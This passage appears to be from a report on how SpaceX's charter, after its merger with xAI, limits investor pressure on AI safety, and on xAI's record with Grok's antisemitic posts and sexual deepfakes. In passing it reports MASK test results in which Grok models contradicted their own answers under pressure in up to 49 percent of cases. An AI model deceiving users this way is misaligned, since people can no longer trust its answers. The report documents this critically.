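Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He holds about 93 percent of Class B, so nobody can remove him without his consent.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that this provision is not common. At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive. A controlling shareholder who objects has to replace the directors, which takes at least a little time and happens in public, and the board's decision stands until then. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk even for a few days if they learned he was about to release a dangerous model.

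The directors might still order him not to release it, because the charter protects his position but not each of his decisions. He could then replace five of them through the Class B vote and the rest through the general vote. SpaceX's charter lets shareholders act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice to other shareholders, if they have enough votes to pass the measure at a meeting. Musk has enough votes to do this alone.

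Class B holders must also approve any change to the rights of Class B shares and certain mergers, so SpaceX can't combine with Tesla unless Musk agrees. Texas law would normally let each class vote separately on some changes that affect it, but SpaceX's charter opts out, so people who own only Class A shares can't block anything as a class. By contrast, when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada law required two-thirds of every class to agree.

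### Calling meetings and making proposals

Shareholders can call a special meeting if together they hold at least half of the shares that can vote on the matter. The rule seems to count shares rather than votes, so shareholders other than Musk, who hold about 54 percent of the shares, could in theory call one without him. Holders of more than nine-tenths of those shares would have to join in, which is very unlikely because many of the shares belong to index funds and small investors.

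Putting a proposal on the agenda of a regular meeting is easier but still restricted. SpaceX's bylaws adopt an optional Texas rule with three conditions:

1. The shareholder or group must hold voting shares worth at least $1 million, or 3 percent of the total.
2. They must have held them for at least six months before the meeting and keep them until it ends.
3. They must solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes, which means asking those holders for their support.

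At December's share price, $1 million is about 7,600 shares. Any large pension fund and many wealthy individuals can meet that condition, but most small shareholders and campaign groups would have to find partners. Anyone who bought shares on the first day of trading will have held them for six months on 12 December 2026.

A SpaceX shareholder can't meet the 67 percent condition without soliciting Musk, because everyone else together has only about 17 percent of the votes. Musk's votes alone come to more than 67 percent, so under the wording of the rule, sending the proposal only to him would seem to be enough. That would cost little, while the same condition could require an expensive mailing campaign at a company with thousands of comparable owners. However, Musk also decides whether the proposal passes.

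A shareholder nominating a director doesn't have to meet the three conditions, but must give advance notice and supply certain information. Musk and the people to whom he may pass his Class B shares are exempt from the notice rules.

### Where shareholders can sue

SpaceX's bylaws send nearly every dispute between shareholders and the company, its directors or its banks to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. This includes claims that directors breached their duties or that SpaceX misled investors. If another court makes a final ruling refusing to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration in Houston. If a court rules the arbitration clause invalid, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.

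In the June version of the prospectus, arbitration is the second step for shareholder claims, and many would never reach it, although Fortune (2026) reported that all of them would have to go to binding arbitration. Securities fraud claims are the most likely to reach arbitration, because only federal courts can hear cases under the main US law against misleading investors in listed companies, so the Texas Business Court could not take them.

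Several of the terms make it less attractive to bring a claim at all:

- Shareholders can't sue as a class or combine their cases unless SpaceX agrees.
- Everyone gives up the right to a jury.
- If more than three similar claims go to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait until the arbitrators have decided that one.
- A shareholder whose claim the arbitrators find frivolous may have to pay SpaceX's legal fees.
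- In court cases about an arbitration award, both sides must file their papers under seal as far as the law allows.

The ban on class actions probably does the most to discourage suits. An investor who lost $2,000 because SpaceX hid a serious problem with Grok would not spend $100,000 on lawyers to recover it. In a class action, thousands of these investors would share the cost. A pension fund that lost $50 million could afford to sue alone.

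A Texas court can review the arbitrators' award for errors of law, much as it would review another court's judgment, which is better for shareholders than the usual terms of arbitration. SpaceX warned investors that courts might refuse to enforce parts of these bylaws.

### What a shareholder would have to prove

Only a shareholder or group with at least 3 percent of SpaceX's shares can bring a derivative suit, the kind that Tesla shareholders brought over xAI. The threshold is about 395 million shares, worth roughly $52 billion at December's price.

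Musk could meet this condition alone, and so could Valor, which had 3.8 percent of SpaceX after the listing. Shareholders could also meet it by combining their holdings. The outside buyers of xAI's Series B to E received about 890 million SpaceX shares in total, so the holders of a little under half of those shares could sue if they had kept their stock and could agree to act together. Kingdom Holding, Tesla and Humain together would fall well short.

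Texas law presumes that a listed company's directors and officers acted in good faith, with enough information, in the company's interest and within the law. A group of shareholders that met the condition would still have to rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove that a director or officer broke a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Because carelessness isn't enough, directors who approved a model without asking whether anyone had tested it would probably not be liable, even if the result was a disaster for SpaceX.

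The same test applies when a director has a personal interest in a deal. A shareholder who thought SpaceX had paid Valor too much for its chip leases could not win merely by showing that Gracias was on both sides. The test is close to the Nevada standard that applied to xAI, so the sale to SpaceX barely changed what xAI's investors would have to prove.

The charter also gives up SpaceX's claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors. If Musk started another AI company, SpaceX's shareholders would have trouble making the argument Tesla's shareholders have made, that the business should have belonged to their company. They could still make it if the opportunity came to him only in his role at SpaceX.

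### Reasons for the structure

Musk gave his reason for keeping control of SpaceX in a post on 15 May 2026, which Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains why he cannot be fired from SpaceX* (2026) reproduced. He wanted the company to concentrate on settling other planets, without "pandering to someone's bullshit quarterly earnings bonus". The reasoning makes some sense for a Mars colony, which would cost a great deal and might earn nothing for decades, so ordinary shareholders could well vote to stop paying for it.

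The prospectus gives more conventional reasons. SpaceX expects its takeover defences to push a hostile bidder to negotiate with the board, which might get shareholders a better price. It also expects that sending disputes to one court will make rulings on Texas law more consistent, but acknowledges that the rules on disputes could discourage lawsuits or make them more expensive.

Some evidence supports Musk's general point. Tian (2026) notes in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* that Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, used similar voting power to fund ten-year bets that paid off. Tian also points to many companies where such shares let failing leaders keep their jobs. Successful founders are easier to remember, so a few famous cases don't show that the arrangement usually works.

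None of these reasons has much to do with AI. The structure could help with safety, because Musk could delay a model for six months and lose a billion dollars of revenue without risking his job, while a chief executive who answered to impatient shareholders might not dare. But nothing obliges him to put safety first, and the same votes protect him if he releases a model too early.

### The pension funds' objections

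The most detailed criticism came in *Letter to SpaceX re* (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026), written on 13 May by three officials who oversee public pension money. They wrote for New York City's pension funds, New York State's fund and CalPERS, which manages the pensions of California's public employees. Together the funds have more than $1 trillion. The letter called the terms "novel and extreme" and the most favourable to management that any company of SpaceX's size had brought to the US market.

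SpaceX warned buyers in advance that the structure would "limit or preclude" their influence, so investors who disliked the terms could decline to buy shares or offer less for them. But Levine and colleagues said their pension funds put much of their money into index funds, which must buy SpaceX shares once the company joins the index they track. The teachers and firefighters whose pensions they manage would then become owners without anyone having judged the terms acceptable.

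The letter made six demands. The officials relied on press reports because SpaceX had not yet published its terms. The right-hand column shows the terms under which SpaceX listed a month later.

| What the pension funds wanted | What SpaceX did |
|---|---|
| One vote per share, or an end to ten-vote shares within seven years | Kept ten-vote shares with no expiry date |
| No rule that lets Musk block his own removal | Kept the rule |
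| A mostly independent board with independent committees, and a chair who isn't chief executive | Five of eight directors independent, and an independent audit committee. Musk is chairman and chief executive, and Gracias sits on the pay and nominating committee |
| No compulsory arbitration | Arbitration if a case can't go to the Texas Business Court |
| No 3 percent threshold for derivative suits | Kept the threshold |
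| Approval of large deals with Musk's other companies by independent directors and by a majority of the other shareholders | Review by the audit committee, with no separate shareholder vote |

SpaceX did part of what the funds wanted on independent directors and deals with insiders, but this was hardly a concession, because Nasdaq requires an independent audit committee anyway. The officials also asked for a meeting, and it is unclear whether they got one.

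The letter overstated two points. It suggested that only Musk was likely to own enough shares to bring a derivative suit, but Valor does too. It also objected that investors could not appeal on the merits after arbitration, but the bylaws allow fairly broad court review. Its main argument is stronger. Each of these terms has a precedent or a defence of its own, but a shareholder who can't outvote Musk would usually turn to the board or the courts, and SpaceX has restricted both options.

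Governance Intelligence reported similar criticism from a shareholder advocacy group, which said SpaceX was removing long-standing protections while concentrating power at the top. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) called the pension funds' objections serious but argued that the dispute was about more than Musk and the power of founders. Texas law lets any listed company there use several of these rules, so other AI companies could adopt them too.

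The pension funds mentioned xAI as another company competing for Musk's attention and as an example of a deal between his businesses. They did not ask SpaceX to change how it tests or releases AI models.

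## The ways an investor could press on safety, and where each one fails

Suppose a pension fund with $1 billion to invest wants xAI to hold back each new Grok model until an outside laboratory has tested it and published the results. In late 2025, $1 billion would have bought about 0.4 percent of xAI in Series E. At SpaceX's early December share price, it buys 0.06 percent of SpaceX and about 0.01 percent of the votes. The fund could press its demand in seven ways, but the two that once had the most force depended on xAI's need for cash.

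### A vote

The fund can put a proposal to SpaceX's annual meeting once it has held its shares for six months. Its $1 billion stake is well above the required minimum.

Musk then votes against the proposal and it fails. The other shareholders together have about 17 percent of the votes, so if everyone voted and 60 percent of their votes backed the fund, the official result would be 10 percent in favour. Even if the proposal passed, it would probably be only advisory. Tesla's directors, for example, agreed to buy xAI shares ten weeks after a proposal to do so had failed.

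The vote would at least show what the other shareholders wanted, because SpaceX has to report the count and anyone can subtract Musk's votes. xAI published no such counts while it was private, so a vote is now a slightly better way to get attention.

### A board seat

In 2025 the fund could have asked for a board seat in return for its money. Now it can nominate a candidate, but Musk's votes decide who wins.

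One director can't stop a release if the others disagree, but can ask for the test results and have a warning written into the minutes. The warning could matter in court because Texas law makes directors liable for knowingly breaking the law, but not for carelessness, and the minutes would show what they knew. The warning would help only if releasing the model was illegal.

The same law protects a director who votes for delay. Shareholders who lost money because Grok came out a month late would have almost no chance of winning a suit against the board. SpaceX's directors are therefore legally free to insist on testing, but Musk's power to replace them holds them back.

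### A term in the investment contract

The fund could also have written its demand into its Series E share purchase agreement, but such a clause would be hard to draft. If it covered only "new models", xAI could release a much more capable system and call it an update. The contract would need a measurable trigger, such as the computing power used in training, and a way of choosing the laboratory. It would also need a deadline, or a slow laboratory could hold up the release indefinitely.

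Finding a remedy is a bigger problem. The fund would struggle to claim damages, since an early release might not cost it any money. A court could order xAI to wait, but Musk might release the model before a judge heard the case.

A right to sell the shares back to xAI would be easier to enforce. But if the contract set the price at what the fund had paid, the fund would give up its gain by selling after xAI's value had risen, and it rose with every round. Even at full value, a $1 billion buyback would have cost xAI about as much as the AI segment spent in eleven days in early 2026.

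If an investor asked for a safety term in the contract, Musk's easiest response was to refuse and sell the shares to another fund. Even if he had accepted the term, it might not have survived xAI's sale to SpaceX. People who buy SpaceX shares on the stock exchange don't negotiate a contract, so ordinary shareholders can no longer ask for such a term.

### Refusing the next round

A fund that can't get the safety term it wants can refuse to invest. But Series E raised about $5 billion more than its target, which is as much as Tesla and Humain put in together, so xAI could have lost that much and still met the target. xAI would have fallen short only if at least five other funds the size of ours had also refused, and Musk could have looked for replacements or borrowed more.

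Musk could also seek money from his other companies, but that depended partly on outsiders. In 2024 he asked X users whether Tesla should invest $5 billion in xAI, on the condition that "several credible outside investors" set the valuation, Fortune reported. If the best-known funds had refused to invest, Tesla's directors would have found it harder to defend the price.

This was the strongest route while xAI was private, but it has weakened quickly. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios, and then made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter.

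But SpaceX still spends far more than it earns. Gerut reported capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate the cash SpaceX had at the end of September would last about eight months without new income. Melissa Otto, who heads research at the forecasting service Visible Alpha, cited forecasts that yearly capital spending would reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and debt $350 billion in 2029. If those forecasts are roughly right, SpaceX will have to keep selling bonds, and the buyers could set conditions if enough of them acted together.

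### Selling the shares

Selling is much easier now that SpaceX is listed.

When an investor sells SpaceX shares, somebody else buys them, so no money leaves the company. The sale affects Musk only if it lowers the share price enough to make new shares, staff pay or acquisitions more expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) found that ethical investors who sell have too little effect on companies' cost of capital to change what those companies do. It recommended keeping the shares and using the votes, but that is little help at SpaceX because of Musk's control.

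SpaceX's share price has already fallen much further than one fund could push it. The shares lost about half their value between June and late July. On 4 August they closed at $125.33, still below the listing price, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Even so, SpaceX spent more on equipment in the third quarter than in the second. Investors that summer were mostly worried about money. If a falling price didn't slow the spending that worried them, it would hardly make Musk delay Grok.

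### A lawsuit

Shareholders who sue over a release they think was reckless have to show that the directors broke a duty or that SpaceX misled investors.

The first kind of claim requires 3 percent of SpaceX's shares, about fifty times what the fund owns. The second has no such minimum, but SpaceX gave itself some protection by warning investors about Grok. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the problems disclosed in SpaceX's listing documents, including explicit images from Grok's less filtered modes. A shareholder would have trouble claiming that SpaceX had hidden these problems, though that difficulty would not apply to a new, undisclosed danger.

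US law gives people who buy shares in an offering a particularly strong claim if the prospectus was misleading, but they must show that their shares came from that offering. Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX from an association of American pension funds and other investors, pointed out that SpaceX was letting early investors sell older shares long before the usual 180-day wait was over. Once the old and new shares mix on the exchange, buyers can't tell which they have. So someone who has bought SpaceX shares since August probably can't bring this claim.

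SpaceX's rules on where shareholders can sue may not last. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that someone will certainly challenge the rules, and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Even a shareholder who won would most likely get money rather than a published safety test.

A lawsuit was also a poor option at xAI. By Series E the company was no longer a benefit corporation, so the fund could not have sued it for neglecting its public purpose.

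### A public campaign

The fund could take its case to newspapers, other shareholders and regulators without owning a minimum stake. It would need evidence, though, and xAI decides what to publish about its own tests.

In May 2026, before the listing, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to potential SpaceX investors about what they called "unpriced risks" at xAI. According to WIRED, they said xAI should have to publish a safety and governance plan if it kept developing the most advanced models. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment.

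Three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, wrote to the company asking for a meeting and for changes to the voting structure, the board and the rules on lawsuits. SpaceX still listed with its ten-vote shares and arbitration rules in place. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that the prospectus did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

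Musk can ignore a public campaign or attack it on X, where he has a huge audience. He has more trouble ignoring the people it might persuade, such as advertisers who could leave X or legislators who could make testing compulsory. A campaign is stronger now that SpaceX is listed, because the company publishes more information and many more people own it. The best time for one was probably just before the listing, when SpaceX was trying to raise $75 billion from the public.

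### Is Musk's control what stops investors?

Musk's votes are enough to defeat any shareholder proposal he dislikes. But it doesn't follow that investors would win without them.

If every SpaceX share had one vote, Musk would still have about 46 percent of the votes, including those from shares he hasn't earned yet. If the holders of three-quarters of the outside shares voted and all opposed him, they would have about 40 percent of all the votes, so he would still win. Outside shareholders wouldn't have much chance unless SpaceX got rid of the ten-vote shares and also stopped him from voting his unearned ones, and even then they would have to be almost unanimous.

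Investors might not want to oppose Musk. A fund makes money if xAI grows, and delaying a product by a month could send customers to a competitor. Apple has no controlling founder, but in February 2024 its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI, with 37.5 percent of the vote in favor. That proposal was only for information, and one that could delay a product would probably have won fewer votes.

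In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which investors did not control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about one model's release, but it shows that investors may use their influence over an AI company to protect the people running it.

Cost is another obstacle. If a campaign for outside testing cost $5 million and saved SpaceX $1 billion in lawsuits and lost advertising, our fund's share of the saving would be about $600,000, so it would lose money by running the campaign alone. Kingdom Holding would also lose money, because its share would be $3.4 million. Valor's share would be $38 million, and it is the only xAI backer with a known holding big enough to make the campaign worthwhile. But if the harm falls on people outside the company who can't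 make SpaceX pay, even Valor has no financial reason to prevent it.

Finally, each investor in a private round could assume that someone else would take its place if it declined to invest. This was probably true for any single fund, given how much money xAI went on to raise. It was less true for the largest funds as a group.

Musk's control is hard to separate from these three other explanations because investors would keep quiet under all four. If his control were the main obstacle, we would expect some funds to have asked for safety terms and left when he refused, but none is known to have done so. The pension funds and the Council of Institutional Investors objected publicly to his control, but they asked for voting rights and access to the courts, not for model testing. The evidence best fits investors who had little power and little interest in using it on safety, though this conclusion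 would be too strong if private requests went unreported.

That could change, because much of the AI segment's revenue now comes from renting out computers. A late Grok model would therefore cost SpaceX's shareholders less than it would have cost xAI's in 2025.

### The case for a founder nobody can remove

Unequal voting rights could also make xAI safer. If Musk delayed a project for safety and the delay cost SpaceX $500 million, he would bear about $200 million of that through his own shares. The other shareholders would bear the rest and couldn't stop him.

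By the same arithmetic, Musk bears only part of the losses from his mistakes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) studied American companies with unequal votes. It found that the further insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits, the more often managers made acquisitions that lost shareholders money, and the more chief executives were paid. Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX is much larger than his share of the profits.

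*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but that the advantage fades over roughly six to nine years. This gives some support to the seven-year limit on ten-vote shares that the Council of Institutional Investors wanted. But both studies measure value to shareholders, and a company can do well for its shareholders while its products harm other people.

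For Musk's control to make Grok safer, several things would have to be true of him:

- He would have to care more about safety than about releasing a model first. His share awards pull the other way, since they reward a higher company value and vast amounts of computing.
- He would have to hear bad news. A former xAI engineer has sued, alleging that the company illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If that is right, other employees have good reason to keep quiet.
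- He would have to pay for the work, even though nobody can make him.
- His successors would have to think the same way, because the ten-vote shares can pass to his heirs.

The third condition is the easiest to check. The May letter to investors cited a Washington Post report that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January 2026. Hiring fifty more at $1 million a year each would have cost $50 million a year, about what the AI segment spent on research and development every two days in early 2026. Shareholders could not have stopped Musk from spending that, and few would have noticed. So far, his freedom from them doesn't seem to have done much for safety.

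### Lenders, staff and governments

Some people can put pressure on xAI without owning any of it, because it needs something they have. Lenders, for example, made SpaceX deal with xAI's old debts, but they are not known to have asked for anything on model testing.

Staff are harder to replace than a single investor. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, amid reports of tension over the pace of product development (Fortune, 2026). But xAI kept building models, and Grok 5 was already in training, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in May (Willison, 2026).

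People who leave one at a time lose their influence when they go. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave together, which helped bring Altman back. A similar threat over safety might work at xAI, but Musk might be more willing than most bosses to let employees leave, since he cut most of Twitter's staff and kept the network running.

The US government has come closest to getting what our fund wants. WIRED reported that xAI expanded an agreement that lets the government test the company's models before public release. The agreement meets our fund's demand only if the government publishes its results and can hold up a release.

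Government buyers could go further by refusing to use a Grok model that hadn't passed a safety test. They would have less success threatening SpaceX as a whole, because the military relies heavily on its rockets and satellites. No known purchase contract requires xAI to publish a safety test.

### The customers who rent xAI's computers

Anthropic and Google now pay SpaceX so much that either could hurt it by leaving. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the two contracts at about $26 billion a year combined. These are their main terms:

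| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at the full rate | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Nvidia chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full payments run | Until May 2029 | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Early exit | Either side, with 90 days' notice | Either side, with 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |
| Disclosed condition on xAI's safety practices | None | None |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up three years of payments, but the deal's 90-day notice period means that SpaceX can count on only a few months of them. The amended prospectus gave the deal an initial term of three months, according to Malik's *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (2026). Musk called it a 180-day lease, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported. He may have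 been adding the notice period to the initial term.

Google's contract, worth roughly $30 billion if it runs to the end, according to The Next Web, also let Google leave if SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery date. That right and the notice period, both listed in Particle News's summary of the filing, are ordinary commercial terms.

The full contracts could contain more. A company can leave ordinary business contracts out of its public filings unless it depends on them substantially. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, argued that a $15 billion-a-year contract should not qualify for that exemption, because SpaceX's whole revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

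The only reported condition on conduct applies to Anthropic. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. According to Euronews (2026), the condition was not in the press release, and nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract.

Anthropic can use its leverage without a special clause, because it can leave on 90 days' notice for any reason, including the way xAI releases Grok. One customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, which is more than SpaceX's operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic left and SpaceX couldn't quickly find another tenant, that profit would probably become a loss.

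No shareholder except Musk can threaten anything close to this. But Anthropic and Google sell models that compete with Grok. If either demanded that xAI delay a release, Musk could say a rival was trying to hold him back, and an agreement between competitors to delay a product could break competition law. They could more safely ask xAI to accept the same outside tests they do, with each company still deciding when to release its own models.

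PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would also cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or up to four months of its payments to SpaceX. Musk can give notice too, and he could then use the chips to train Grok. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide for himself what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

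## xAI's safety record and what investors did

Grok failed in public several times while xAI was raising most of its money, so investors had chances to object, walk away or ask for a lower price. In 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for a safety policy, and Grok praised Hitler on X. Around the New Year, Grok was turning photographs of real people, including children, into thousands of sexualised images an hour. xAI's share price rose from $21.65 at the end of 2024 to $75.46 in February 2026.

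### A safety policy and its deadlines

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February 2025. The draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet started developing, so it set no rules for any version of Grok that people could use. xAI promised an updated policy within three months and repeated the promise in a copy dated 20 February.

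Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed that xAI missed its 10 May deadline to update its draft AI safety framework. Critics also complained that the draft named few specific ways to reduce risk. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, called xAI's risk management "very weak" in a study cited in TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*.

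Four days after the deadline, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the written instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and started publishing those instructions. The next month, xAI borrowed $5 billion with no known safety conditions.

The next version of the policy came out on 20 August 2025, more than three months late, and was the first to cover models already in use. xAI (2025) divided the dangers into malicious use and loss of control, and set some numerical limits. One limit used MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict its answers in neutral conditions. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the test cases. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of them and Grok 4.1, released that November, in up to 49 percent. Both passed,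 but the limit was weak because it allowed a model to lie in almost half of the cases.

xAI (2025) published another version on 31 December under a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It sorts what xAI tests for into three groups:

- abuse potential, such as how easily users can get around a model's safeguards
- concerning propensities, such as a tendency to deceive users
- dual-use capabilities, such as skill at hacking.

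xAI's reasoning is that each behaviour affects some dangers more than others. Better hacking skills make a rogue AI more likely, for example, but do little to help a terrorist who wants a biological weapon.

A California law requiring large AI developers to publish such frameworks took effect the next day. In the 30 June 2026 version of its framework, xAI (2026) adopted terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter it had signed the previous summer. These dates suggest that legislators did more than investors to get xAI to write down its policies. An investor could have privately asked for the same thing, but the law is enough to explain the timing.

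### Grok 4 and the antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI had recently added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. The company deleted many of the posts and temporarily stopped the account from writing text replies.

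xAI apologised four days later. It said that a change to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. On this account the underlying language model was not at fault. xAI removed the code and published new instructions. The explanation is plausible, because small changes to a system prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. But trying out the change on a few hundred hostile posts first would probably have exposed the problem.

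Most of the outside pressure came from governments and campaigners. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. But on 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts. It did so without a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model and the results of its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. With Grok 4.1, xAI published the card on the day of release, so something had improved by the autumn. Criticism from rivals, the coming California law and the EU code are all possible reasons, and so is a private word from an investor.

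The posts had no visible effect on xAI's funding. News of SpaceX's $2 billion investment came out within days, and in September Qatar's state fund joined a share sale that valued xAI at $200 billion, compared with $113 billion in June. No investor is known to have publicly asked for Grok 4's missing safety results.

### The deepfakes and the end of Series E

People had been using Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025, and in late December the practice suddenly became popular on X. A user would reply to a woman's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Users didn't have to get around the model's safeguards, which made this a more basic failure than the jailbreaks discussed in xAI's framework.

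One analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, estimated that Grok produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour. The North Carolina Department of Justice cited a New York Times count of 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 41 percent of them sexualised images of women. Those sexualised images come to about 8,000 an hour, roughly in line with the first estimate.

Grok generated a very large number of images, and in a sample of 20,000 from the last week of December, about 2 percent appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. Researchers at AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, also recovered 800 images and videos made on Grok's own website and app, where the content was more explicit. Almost a tenth of these appeared to show very young people in sexual acts. The 800 were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for the site as a whole.

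xAI announced the completion of Series E on Tuesday 6 January, while the 24-hour count was still running. Schroeder, in *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion as Grok is investigated for deepfakes*, remarked that investors "seemingly didn't mind". The dates make this a little unfair to most of them. About 70 percent of the Series E money had come in by the end of December, before the scandal was widely reported, and many of the other buyers had probably committed themselves in the autumn.

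The comment better fits investors who agreed to buy later. Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion on 16 January, two days after California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Humain followed with $3 billion in February. Together they supplied about five-sixths of the money that came in after New Year. Investors paid an average of just under $75.46 a share, the same as before. Humain supplied about half the money, so it can't have received much of a discount.

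### xAI's response and who pressed for it

xAI's first reactions were dismissive. It answered reporters with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies", and Musk joked about a picture of a toaster in a bikini. X told users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. He also accused the British government, which was considering a ban on X, of looking for an excuse for censorship.

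xAI restricted Grok's image tools in steps. On 9 January it stopped Grok's account from posting images in reply to users who didn't pay, though everyone could still use the editing button on X and Grok's website and app. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothes, but testers soon found that some still could. By 19 March only paying subscribers could make images on Grok's website and app, but in June reporters still found sexual deepfakes of famous women there.

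The next table lists who had pressed xAI, and what is known of the result.

| Who | What they did in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok from 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok from 11 January | xAI added safeguards; access returned on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok from 16 January | xAI promised to remove certain tools; access returned on 21 January |
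| UK regulators | Opened investigations in January and February | No known outcome |
| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January | xAI announced new limits the same day |
| 35 US attorneys general | Sent demands on 23 January | No known formal agreement |
| French prosecutors | Searched X's Paris offices on 3 February | Musk did not attend a hearing in April |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law | Unclear |
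| Campaigners and US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove the apps | Grok still has apps for both companies' phones |
| xAI's investors | No known public action | None |

Malaysia and the Philippines got the clearest results, and did so within two weeks. Both controlled access to their users, which xAI wanted, and could restore it once xAI made a specific change. California's investigation coincided with the largest change, but the British regulator Ofcom had opened its own two days earlier, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

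The attorneys general asked xAI to explain how it would prevent new nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, delete existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. They acknowledged that xAI's first measures appeared to have reduced the number of images.

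Ten months later, two states sued SpaceX. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they filed separate but coordinated suits on 23 November, the first by any US state on this issue (the city of Baltimore had sued in March). The states say SpaceX misled people about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy" mode without proper safeguards. They want new protections for consumers, so a court could impose the kind of change that no investor is known to have requested.

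Women depicted in the images have also sued. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. SpaceX's rules on where investors can sue don't bind these women because they aren't suing as shareholders. xAI says users are to blame, and in July it sued some people who had made sexualised deepfakes, according to the German article *Grok-Skandal* (2026). Suing users may deter a few, but it doesn't address the states' complaint about how SpaceX designed the product.

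Advertisers could have hurt X quickly, but it is unclear whether any large one left over the images.

### The departure of the founders

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, and by March 2026 all of them had left. Igor Babuschkin, who had led much of the engineering, left in August 2025, a month after Grok's antisemitic posts, to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, among other things. One co-founder cited illness, and the departures in early 2026 came amid reports of tension over the pace of product development. This doesn't prove that safety concerns drove them out, but xAI was losing people who might have told Musk that a release was not ready during the months when such warnings would have been most useful.

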